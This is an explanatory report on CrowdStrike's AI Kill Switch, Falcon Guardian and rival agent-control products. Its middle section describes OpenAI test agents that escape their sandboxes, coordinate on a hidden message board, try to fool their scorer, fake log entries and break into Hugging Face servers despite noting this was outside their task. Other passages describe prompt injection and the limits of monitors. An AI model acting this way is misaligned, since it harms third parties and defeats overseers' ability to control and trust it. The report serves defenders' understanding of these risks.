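# CrowdStrike's AI agent kill switch and its purchases of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode (November 2026)

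## What AI agents are and how companies watch them

On 3 November 2026, at its Fal.Con Europe conference in Barcelona, the American security company CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch", a control that lets a company's security staff stop AI agents that have gone wrong. The same day it said it had agreed to buy Fiddler AI, which monitors and explains what agents do, and Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, cited *Wall Street Journal* figures of about $400 million for Fiddler and about $95 million for Dreadnode.

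An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent sends its output to a program that acts on it. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), an essay on agent security, lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw among the agents that now run on endpoints, the industry's word for computers on which people or agents work, such as laptops and servers.

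### How an agent works

A common case is a coding agent on an employee's laptop. Suppose a programmer at an insurance company wants to know why a test of the billing program fails, and asks the agent to repair the fault. The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The programmer types the instruction into the agent program, which runs on the laptop.
2. The program sends the instruction to an AI model, usually over the internet to the servers of the firm that offers the model. It adds a list of the available tools, for instance one that runs commands and one that edits files.
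3. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Here it is the command that starts the failing test.
4. The program runs that command on the laptop, under the programmer's own account, and collects the result: an error message that points to a line of code.
5. The program adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model, which returns the next tool call.

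In further rounds, the agent opens the file, changes the line and runs the test again. The loop ends when the model returns a plain answer instead of a tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops it. Some agents ask for the user's approval before each command, though users can often turn this off.

The model only produces text, which the agent program turns into actions on the laptop. It receives the programmer's instructions, files, web pages and error messages as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent will read so that the model follows them instead of the programmer's.

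### Where a company can break the loop

Each step of the loop depends on something that a company can take away.

The most direct target is the process, the agent program running on the computer. Security software can end it and any commands it has started. This takes effect immediately, but only on computers running that software, and the user can restart the agent unless a rule forbids it.

A company can also cut the traffic to the model. Without a reply from the model, the agent can't make its next tool call, although a command that has already started will run to its end. Many companies route this traffic through an AI gateway, a relay where they can inspect, log or block it. The gateway can't block an agent that reaches its model by another route, or a model that runs on the laptop itself. CrowdStrike's switch starts at this point in the loop. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced it as a way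 to quickly control access to AI models and as a foundation for wider containment of agents.

A company can also cut off an agent's access by revoking its login credentials, which are the passwords, keys and temporary tokens it uses to open company systems. This works wherever the agent runs. But a coding agent often borrows the employee's own login, so revoking it locks the employee out too. One remedy is to give every agent its own identity. CrowdStrike sells a service for this called Agentic IdP (an identity provider, or IdP, is the system that checks logins). According to SiliconANGLE, the service grants an agent access only for the length of a task, and never more privilege than the person who started the agent has.

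Companies can also restrict an agent's tools. Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Blocking one MCP connection removes one ability and leaves the rest, though an agent with a general command line can often get the same result by typing a command. Guardrails are more fine-grained filters that check individual prompts, outputs or actions and block the forbidden ones. They can miss a harmful task if each of its steps is permissible.

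Security staff can also cut a computer off from the network, leaving only the connection to their own management console. This stops an agent from sending data out or reaching other machines, but it also stops the employee's work. Zscaler sells more selective network controls, and CrowdStrike agreed on 23 November 2026 to buy it for about $43.9 billion in shares. The purchase would combine device protection and network access controls in one company as CrowdStrike seeks a larger part in how companies secure AI agents (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*).

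### CrowdStrike and its sensor

CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity, mostly by subscription. Its Falcon platform covers endpoints, cloud computing, user identities and data, and the company also hunts for intruders on customers' systems and helps after a break-in. Revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2026 rose 28% from a year earlier to $1.58 billion, including $1.50 billion from subscriptions. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, was $6.26 billion. These figures come from the company's stock-market filing of 23 November, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Net income for the quarter was $24.9 million.

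CrowdStrike's business depends on the Falcon sensor, a program that customers install on each endpoint. The company says it runs on hundreds of millions of endpoints and calls it a kernel-level sensor. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, so software at that level can record and block these events. It can also crash the computer, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did to millions of Windows machines around the world in July 2024.

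The sensor is the working part of what the industry calls endpoint detection and response (EDR). Older antivirus programs mainly compared files with a list of known malicious ones. EDR looks at behaviour:

- The sensor records which program started which other program, under whose account, and what files and network addresses each of them used.
- Detection software, partly on the computer and partly in CrowdStrike's cloud, compares the sequence of events with patterns typical of attacks. A text document that starts a command line, which downloads a program, which reads the stored passwords, fits such a pattern even if every file involved is new.
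- On a match the sensor can block the action, end the process or isolate the computer, and an analyst can follow the recorded chain back to its start.

CrowdStrike argues that the endpoint is the right place to oversee AI agents because the device is where an agent reasons, plans and runs code, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Falcon Guardian, launched on 1 September 2026, is CrowdStrike's product for finding, watching and controlling agents there.

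The argument for watching agents at the endpoint is sound for the code that agents run but weaker for their reasoning, which usually takes place on the model provider's servers and reaches the laptop only as text. Not all agents run on a company's endpoints, either. CrowdStrike's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the American standards agency NIST, points out that employees often set up agents inside rented web applications, with no central tool to govern them. CrowdStrike also sells coverage for cloud services and web applications, but its lead over competitors lies in the number of sensors it already has on endpoints, so its argument for the endpoint also promotes its own product.

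### Why valid credentials make an agent hard to judge

EDR was developed to distinguish what intruders do from what employees do. An agent makes this harder because it works with the privileges of the person who started it. When the coding agent opens a file, the operating system records that the programmer's account opened it. In announcing Guardian, CrowdStrike (2026) described agents' behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity".

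Security teams know the problem from human intruders, who often log in with stolen passwords. According to CrowdStrike's submission to NIST, the abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of cloud incidents. An intruder with a stolen password can leave clues, such as a login from an unusual country or at three in the morning. The coding agent leaves no such clues because it runs on the right laptop, during working hours, in the account of the person who started it.

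Agents also do many things that look suspicious even when an honest programmer does them. They download packages from the internet, write small scripts and run them immediately, search through folders and read configuration files that contain keys. Detection rules written to catch attackers flag some of this activity. In July 2026 CrowdStrike said that agents triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans on the endpoints it monitors. A lead is a signal that an analyst should look into, and CrowdStrike did not say what share of them turned out to be harmful. The figure is therefore better evidence of analysts' workload than of the danger from agents.

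The software needs more than the account name to tell an agent's actions from an employee's. It can trace the chain of processes: a command that the coding agent started has the agent program as its parent, while a command that the programmer typed does not. If the software can also read the prompts and tool calls, it can link a file access to the instruction that led to it. The process chain shows who acted, but not whether the action was acceptable.

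Written rules only cover situations that somebody foresaw. AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, told reporters before the Barcelona conference that an agent is hardest to deal with when it behaves unusually without breaking a rule, Alspach reported. CrowdStrike therefore learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave, and raises an alarm when the agent departs from that pattern. Banks detect card fraud in much the same way. The method should suit an agent that files the same report every night, but it probably suits a coding agent less well, because its work changes from day to day, and a newly installed agent has no history to compare with.

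Companies may have little time for any of this. According to figures CrowdStrike gave NIST, human intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. An agent with valid credentials may already have access to the systems such an intruder is trying to reach.

### What "rogue" means

In its summary of its Barcelona announcements, CrowdStrike (2026) promises the power to "terminate rogue agents at the root". A rogue agent here means one that acts outside what its owner allowed. The term covers three situations.

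An attacker may have hijacked the agent. In early 2026 attackers targeted ClawHub, a public registry where OpenClaw users download skills, add-ons that teach an agent a new task. According to CrowdStrike, agents that used a tampered skill silently sent data out. Prompt injection can have the same result without an add-on. For example, the coding agent reads a web page about its error message, the page contains a hidden instruction to upload the folder of keys, and the model returns a tool call that does so.

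An agent may also pursue its assigned task in a way its owner forbids. CrowdStrike's threat hunters saw an agent with a data-sharing task try to upload sensitive company files to a public file-sharing repository. The owner wanted the files shared, but not publicly. CrowdStrike presents this as an unintended risk, not an attack.

The agent may also be faulty. For example, a model might misread an error message and delete the wrong folder, or a bug in the agent program might send the same request a thousand times. In these cases, nobody is steering the agent, and it is not bypassing any rule to finish its work.

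The three causes can look identical from the outside. For example, an agent might upload company files to a public site because of a hidden instruction, because the approved service was down and the model switched to another method, or because a settings file contained the wrong address. The sensor would record the same process, account and destination each time. Even the case from CrowdStrike's threat hunters has two possible explanations, since the agent may have disregarded a ban on public sites or may have had no information that the site was public. Only the prompts, tool calls and settings could show which explanation is correct.

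The cause matters less for the decision to stop the agent than for what staff do afterwards. After a hijacking, the attacker may hold copies of the credentials, and other agents can still read the tampered skill or web page, so staff also have to revoke the credentials and block the source. An agent that took a forbidden route may well take it again if staff restart it with the same task and permissions, so they have to narrow its permissions or change its instructions. If the agent was faulty, staff have to repair it and may also need to restore the folder it deleted from a backup.

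## July and August 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the first agent kill switches

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to pass a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had hijacked the agents. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and within two weeks two start-ups, both citing the incident, had announced "kill switches" for companies' agents.

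### The break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent vulnerable software and asks it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the full safeguards of its public products to find out what the models were capable of. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

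Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software packages. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another there, and that flaws in the store let them reach the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

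Many of these agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

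METR concludes that this was the main motive, ahead of stealing answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Many agents noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task but continued anyway, though a few refused.

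METR's figures are estimates. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the text, although METR says no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions.

About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the log showed one command while a different one ran. METR saw only small trials of this, but it makes an agent's own log a less reliable basis for deciding whether to stop the agent.

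### How the two companies noticed and stopped the agents

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents it was dealing with. KQED's report that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down on its own is right about the final cut-off on 13 July, but METR found that many agents' runs, including those of every coordinator it identified, had already ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons it does not know. OpenAI was still unaware of the attack.

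OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was not required. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down. Responders took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

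The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool picked up unusual use of the store's credentials. OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face's disclosure the next day. OpenAI describes a shutdown in stages:

- On 19 and 20 July it stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test from starting at all. Staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the sandboxes' outside connections.
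- By 23 July it had reported all work with the research model's family shut down and had locked away the model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July it shut down one more version that the earlier sweep had missed.

The later steps look partly like precautions, but a company that controlled the models, the sandboxes and the internal network still needed ten days to be sure it had found everything. One difficulty was that stopping an agent does not delete what it has stored elsewhere. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

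In *License to Kill* (2026), ABI Research analyst Aisling Dawson blames OpenAI for relying on revoking the agents' access when it should also have contained them. The events of 5 to 8 July support her criticism. But she overstates the failure when she writes that OpenAI had no internal monitoring to detect the attempts. Alerts fired on 27 June and 5 July, and staff underestimated what they had found.

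OpenAI did lack one kind of monitoring on these tests, software that reads agents' written reasoning as they work. OpenAI says the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But by then it had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors, so the system it had in July would probably have performed worse.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. CrowdStrike knew the incident first-hand because OpenAI had brought it in as an outside expert to check the main findings.

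### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and being a public nuisance. The suit alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

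Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports and new safeguards it has produced since July.

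California's case may depend heavily on Bonta's claim, quoted by Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". What OpenAI's staff knew at the time, and who knew it, will therefore matter. OpenAI's technical report contains evidence he could use. Staff knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. In May, agents in other training runs had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July break-in. In OpenAI's defence, agents misusing an internal store is much less serious than an attack on another company, and OpenAI says its incident leaders had not grasped the significance of the board.

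### Kill switches on sale before November

Vendors were selling ways to stop agents before July. Okta, which manages companies' logins, announced a product for AI agents in March 2026 and planned its general release for 30 April, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Okta unveils security blueprint for enterprise AI agents* (2026). In its announcement, Okta promised customers "the ultimate 'kill switch'" and the ability to revoke access instantly.

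ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' internal processes, showed its own kill switch on stage in Las Vegas on 5 May. Lichtenberg (2026) described the demonstration in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*. A simulated alert reported that an agent had received hidden instructions to set shipping prices to one dollar. Pressing a button made the system revoke the agent's permissions, trace what it had done and open a security incident.

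After OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July, and on 27 July the start-up JetStream Security released a product called "AI Kill Switch", the name CrowdStrike would use in November. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that such a product is needed. The product records each agent's access rights, so a customer can revoke one agent's rights, and later restore them, while the other agents keep working. JetStream's investors include CrowdStrike's Falcon Fund.

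Straiker, a start-up that tests and protects AI agents, followed on 4 August with its "Agentic Kill Switch". JetStream had announced its switch eight days earlier and ServiceNow had shown one three months before, so Straiker's was not the industry's first in any ordinary sense, though its head of product, Shah (2026), called it that in *The Agentic Kill Switch*. It offers more ways to intervene than most. Security staff can take away an agent's tools, freeze its memory, suspend its session or halt a whole fleet of agents. The switch covers coding agents and agents that companies build on agent-building platforms, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Straiker launches kill switch for enterprise AI agents*.

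Straiker is less clear about who triggers the kill switch. Most of its launch post says the security team does, but one passage describes a tool that cuts an agent off as soon as it shows a risk of going rogue, which sounds automatic. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch*, a product page updated on 6 November, describes a control that security teams use. It adds isolating an agent to the list of options and leaves out freezing its memory.

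Other vendors cut agents off from the network or from data. Portnox (2026), a seller of network access controls, announced on 18 August that its product could automatically block an agent's connections when CrowdStrike, SentinelOne or Microsoft software reported a raised risk. The CrowdStrike integration already existed, but the Microsoft Defender one was new. Enterprise Security Tech's undated report *TrustLogix Unveils AI Agent Kill Switch to Combat Growing ShadowAI Risks* describes a switch that revokes an agent's access to company data.

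| Control | Announced | What it cuts | Who or what triggers it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta for AI Agents | March 2026 | The agent's supply of new access tokens | An administrator, by hand | Okta |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | Switch shown 5 May 2026 | The agent's permissions | A person pressing a button | Lichtenberg |
| JetStream AI Kill Switch | 27 July 2026 | One agent's access rights | The customer, on demand | JetStream Security |
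| Straiker Agentic Kill Switch | 4 August 2026 | Tools, memory, session or a whole fleet | The security team | Shah |
| Portnox | 18 August 2026 | Network and application access | Software, on a risk signal | Portnox |
| TrustLogix TrustAI | Undated | Access to company data | The customer | Enterprise Security Tech |

Most of these controls take away something the agent needs but leave the agent program running. That may be enough if the agent can do nothing useful without the company's systems. It is less effective against an agent that has picked up other credentials, as the July agents did, because revoking access the company issued doesn't disable a password the agent found on the internet. A network block can stop such an agent if its traffic passes through a network the company controls. Straiker is the only vendor in the table that explicitly promises to suspend the agent's session.

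Nearly all the information about how well the switches work comes from the vendors. JetStream and Straiker both promise to stop an agent "in seconds", but in their announcements neither company gives a measured time or says when timing starts. The claim that JetStream's switch leaves other agents running also comes only from JetStream. ServiceNow did demonstrate its switch to an audience, but with a simulated attack that it had prepared itself.

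Okta's documentation undercuts the company's marketing. According to its support page, an administrator must disable three separate components by hand, and tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire unless someone also revokes them. Okta plans automatic triggers but has not released them.

The July incident is also an imperfect argument for buying any of these products. OpenAI's agents were running in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, while most companies use released versions. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the public ChatGPT's setup and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

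Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, told a story in Las Vegas that is closer to the risk an ordinary company faces. An agent with too much access had deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. A kill switch that works within seconds of a person's decision would have been too late, because someone would first have had to notice the problem.

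Automatic triggers like Portnox's avoid that delay, but they depend on accurate alarms, and agents doing legitimate work already set off some of the rules written to catch attackers. Straiker advertises that its detection models catch 98.1% of attacks, but its launch post doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A company that let such alarms cut agents off automatically could stop a lot of legitimate work.

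## From AI filtering to Falcon Guardian, September 2025 to September 2026

CrowdStrike took about a year to assemble the product it later added the kill switch to. It started with a filter for what people type into chatbots and extended it in stages to cover agents that run commands on employees' computers.

### Pangea and the first filter

The filter came from Pangea, a start-up that Oliver Friedrichs and Sourabh Satish founded in 2021, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike announced on 16 September 2025 that it would buy the company for a reported price of about $260 million. Pangea's software inspected the text passing between users, applications and AI models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it detected prompt injection using rules of thumb, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and specially trained language models. The software could redact or block forbidden content,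 such as malicious web addresses.

On 15 December 2025 CrowdStrike released the technology to all customers as Falcon AI Detection and Response (AIDR), a name modelled on EDR. AIDR works through "collectors", small pieces of software that customers install where AI traffic passes. These included browser extensions to cover the chatbots employees use, code libraries that developers could build into their own applications, and a relay for MCP connections (CrowdStrike, 2025). A collector sends text to AIDR, which checks it against the customer's policy and reports, redacts or blocks what it finds, according to Lapine's (2025) release notes. Redaction can preserve the format of the data. For example, AIDR can replace a card number with another number of the same length, so a program that expects a card number still works.

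AIDR could already check agents, but mainly those that a developer had connected to it. AJ Shipley, the product chief, later said that Pangea had protected prompts that humans start, whereas "agents don't type, they act". *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian Secures Autonomous AI Agents* (Smith, 2026) quotes him describing Guardian as a marriage of Pangea's work with the Falcon platform's view of the operating system.

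### Moving to the endpoint

The first step in that direction came on 23 March 2026. CrowdStrike's sensors had by then detected more than 1,800 different AI applications on customers' devices, and nearly 160 million separate instances of them, according to CrowdStrike (2026). The company announced three endpoint features:

- The sensor's existing records of commands, files and network connections would help staff trace suspicious activity back to an agent and isolate the computer.
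- A discovery tool would list the AI applications, agents, MCP servers and locally run models on each machine.
- AIDR would inspect prompts in desktop applications such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor, as it already did in browsers.

The press release describes all three in the present tense. But in a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) said that the desktop inspection was "pre-beta", a stage before public testing, and due the following quarter. A similar check for agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio was due in CrowdStrike's first financial quarter, which ended in April, but CrowdStrike did not announce its release until 30 July. CrowdStrike's launch announcements, including Guardian's, therefore need to be read alongside its release dates.

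CrowdStrike had no AI gateway of its own, so in June it connected AIDR to other companies' gateways. CrowdStrike (2026) named eight partners, including Databricks, Google Cloud, Kong and Microsoft Azure. AIDR can inspect a prompt at the partner's gateway before it reaches the model, and can block or rewrite a risky reply. At least four of the eight connections were not new, since AIDR already worked with LiteLLM, Kong, Google's Apigee and Azure's gateway in December.

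One of the new partners was JetStream Security, which released its own "AI Kill Switch" six weeks later. Its chief executive, Raj Rajamani, warned in his supporting quote for the gateway announcement that gateways alone give only "surface-level visibility".

### Finding agents and choosing which may run

CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian in Las Vegas on 1 September as the successor to AIDR. It kept the existing filters and added functions for agents on endpoints.

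The first is an inventory of the agent programs on each computer, including dormant ones and "shadow" agents that employees have installed without approval. The sensor looks for these programs and records who deployed each one and its security status. CrowdStrike's press release lists this feature for Windows and macOS, while its launch post, CrowdStrike (2026), adds Linux. The press release is probably accurate, because in late November CrowdStrike's product page still marked agent discovery on Linux as "coming soon".

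Security staff can then decide which agents may run. An insurance company could, for instance, allow Claude Code and forbid OpenClaw on all its laptops. SiliconANGLE reported that Guardian blocks any agent not on the approved list. CrowdStrike's launch post uses the narrower phrase "supported AI agent types", so a customer might see a little-known agent in the inventory but be unable to block it this way.

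The list also permits or blocks agents by type, so it keeps unapproved products off the laptops but does nothing about an approved one that goes wrong. The programmer's coding agent, for example, would stay on the permitted list even if a hidden instruction on a web page took it over.

### From the prompt to its effects

For an approved agent, staff need the instructions behind its actions as well as the process records. Guardian joins the sensor's records to the agent's own activity and arranges both in one chain, which CrowdStrike calls the Agent Graph. For the coding agent that repairs the billing test, the chain would run as follows:

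1. The programmer's prompt asks the agent to repair the test.
2. The identity shows whose account the agent is using.
3. The tool calls show what the model asked the agent program to do, and which skills or MCP servers it used.
4. The process records show which commands those tool calls started.
5. The file and network records show what the commands read, changed or sent.

An analyst who notices that the agent has read a folder of keys can follow the chain back to the prompt. The analyst can also look for other agents that used the same skill to measure the "blast radius", the industry's term for everything a compromised agent could have affected. In its July preview, CrowdStrike said the analyst could then issue a single rule that stops a malicious skill from running anywhere in the company.

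This improves on process records alone, at least for the agents that Guardian supports, and would help distinguish a hijacked agent from a faulty one. But even a complete record of actions doesn't establish whether the agent was allowed to take them. Futurum analyst Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, argues that permission applies to goals more than to single actions, and that "no runtime layer can reconstruct intent that was never recorded". For example, an instruction to repair a test doesn't specify whether the agent may edit the live billing database to make the test pass.

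### Checks inside the agent

Guardian can also intervene while an agent is working, through hooks. A hook is a point at which an agent program pauses and consults other software before it continues. CrowdStrike had announced hooks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 30 July. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector*, the technical documentation, describes three of them:

- When the programmer submits a prompt, AIDR can block it before the model receives it.
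- When the model returns a tool call, AIDR can block or alter the call before it runs.
- When the tool has finished, AIDR can block or alter the result.

At each hook, Claude Code sends the text to CrowdStrike's servers and receives a decision. The second hook offers the best chance to prevent damage, because the command has already run by the third. The third is still useful against prompt injection. If the agent has fetched a web page containing a hidden instruction, AIDR can in principle remove the instruction before the model reads it.

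The hooks don't pass on the model's replies, its extended reasoning or the context given to subagents, the helper agents to which Claude Code delegates work. AIDR therefore evaluates a tool call without access to the reasoning behind it. The documentation lists the errors that appear when CrowdStrike's servers fail or reject a request, but doesn't specify whether Claude Code then carries out the action. A programmer could also delete the hooks from a personal settings file, so CrowdStrike advises companies to put them in managed settings, which only an administrator can change.

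Before the September launch, CrowdStrike had announced hooks for only one endpoint coding agent, Claude Code. The CrowdStrike platform page lists hooks for OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor among the November releases.

### Checks on the network

Guardian also gets information from network inspection, in which the sensor reads AI traffic entering or leaving the computer. This needs no support from the agent program and works with any browser. According to CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection*, it covers a fixed list of applications, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and, with newer sensor versions, Codex.

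But according to the same documentation, network inspection works only on Windows and only in "report-only mode", so it can record a forbidden prompt but can't stop it. It also ignores file attachments and any event larger than one mebibyte, about a million bytes. According to the late-November product page, network inspection also provides "enforcement", but the documentation contradicts this. Customers who need to block prompts in a browser have to use CrowdStrike's browser extension.

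### The 99% figure

All these checkpoints depend on software that can recognise an attack. CrowdStrike tracks more than 200 prompt injection techniques, up from about 180 in December 2025. On Guardian's September product page, it advertised 99% "detection efficacy" against prompt attacks, with a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributes both numbers to "internal benchmark testing" but does not list the attacks used or give the number of harmless prompts in the test.

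The 99% figure is older than Guardian. Pangea claimed "over 99% efficacy" in February 2025. When CrowdStrike bought Pangea that September, CrowdStrike (2025) put the figure at "up to 99%" in under 30 milliseconds, again from internal tests, on graphics processors placed close to the user. Lapine (2026) noted that in March 2026 CrowdStrike replaced its detector with an ensemble, a group of models that work together, to improve accuracy. The advertised percentage hardly changed over this period, but the advertised delay more than tripled. The ensemble may be slower, or the two tests may have used different hardware.

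A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocked every message would catch 100% of attacks. If the filter ran 100,000 checks a day on a company's agents and blocked 1% of harmless messages, it would interrupt legitimate work about 1,000 times a day. Even if it really caught 99% of attacks, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

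The delay is less of a concern. A coding agent that made 200 tool calls would pass through 400 checks, which at 100 milliseconds each would add 40 seconds to a job that may last an hour. *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian*, an analyst note from NAND Research, says independent security teams have yet to test the claimed detection rate. It adds that specialist companies are often further ahead in detecting prompt injection, though they lack CrowdStrike's sensors.

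### Identities for agents and models for security

The day after the Guardian launch, CrowdStrike introduced its Agentic Identity Provider so that agents no longer need to use employees' logins. After Guardian finds an agent, the identity provider adds it to a directory and issues it an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. When the agent needs a company system, it receives a short-lived token that gives access only to what the task requires. CrowdStrike (2026) says that every action stays linked to the person or program the agent is working for. A second service, Continuous Identity, grants or denies access and can withdraw it if the risk changes. It uses technology from SGNL, which CrowdStrike had also bought.

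Shipley gave the example of a finance employee who asks an agent for a report. The agent decides that it needs a developers' code repository, which the employee has no right to open, and the system blocks access. He also applied the idea to the Hugging Face break-in. Separate identities would keep such agents from working together to reach systems they had no right to use, he said in SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026).

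That argument is only partly convincing. Separate identities would have made it easier to see which agent did what and to cut off one at a time. But the July agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials and through flaws in its software, and a system that accepts a stolen password does not check the agent's own identity. Customers could not yet test the idea either, since CrowdStrike had presented the identity provider as forthcoming, according to Montenegro.

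CrowdStrike also launched SafeMind, a family of AI security models that it developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA. One model, Red Tempest, looks for ways to attack a system, and another, Blue Solano, looks for ways to block those attacks. Software repeatedly sets the two against each other so that both improve. CrowdStrike trained the models on data from its sensors and from 15 years of responding to break-ins (CrowdStrike, 2026). It advertises a 29% higher detection rate than leading general models and 99% lower costs. Montenegro traces these figures to the company's own evaluations. SafeMind became part of Guardian's attack detection in the November releases.

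### What was missing in September

CrowdStrike announced Guardian's own AI gateway at the launch as a way to control AI traffic beyond the endpoint, but it was still in pre-beta. General release was due in the company's fourth financial quarter, November to January. Falcon Complete for Guardian, a service in which CrowdStrike's analysts watch a customer's agents around the clock, was due by the end of October. Controls over which skills, models and MCP servers an agent could use were also still on the roadmap, according to Montenegro.

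Staff could already keep a type of agent from running, block a tool call in Claude Code or isolate a whole computer, but they had no CrowdStrike gateway for cutting agents off from their models. In the interview SiliconANGLE published on 3 September, Shipley was asked whether there was a kill switch for a rogue agent. He said CrowdStrike did not have one, at least not in the form customers might expect, but that the idea was worth exploring. He said security was a "shared responsibility" in the meantime, because only the customer knows how critical each of its systems is. CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch two months later.

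## 3 November 2026, how the AI Kill Switch works

CrowdStrike's customers could use the AI Kill Switch from the day the company announced it, but it did less than the press release suggested. The version on sale cut agents off from their AI models at a gateway. CrowdStrike was still developing the part that shuts down an agent on the computer where it runs, although several news reports described that part as available.

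### What CrowdStrike sold and what it promised

Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the press release at length. In it, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can end a rogue agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut its access to the company network. CrowdStrike uses the present tense ("can") for these actions, but later writes that the switch "will give" the person in charge of security the final control.

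EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported on the evening of the launch that customers could already block an agent's access to its models, through either CrowdStrike's Falcon AI Gateway or another vendor's gateway to which the agent was connected. CrowdStrike planned to add the ability to terminate agents on endpoints soon but gave no date. It was still working on controls for cloud services, identities, web applications and browsers.

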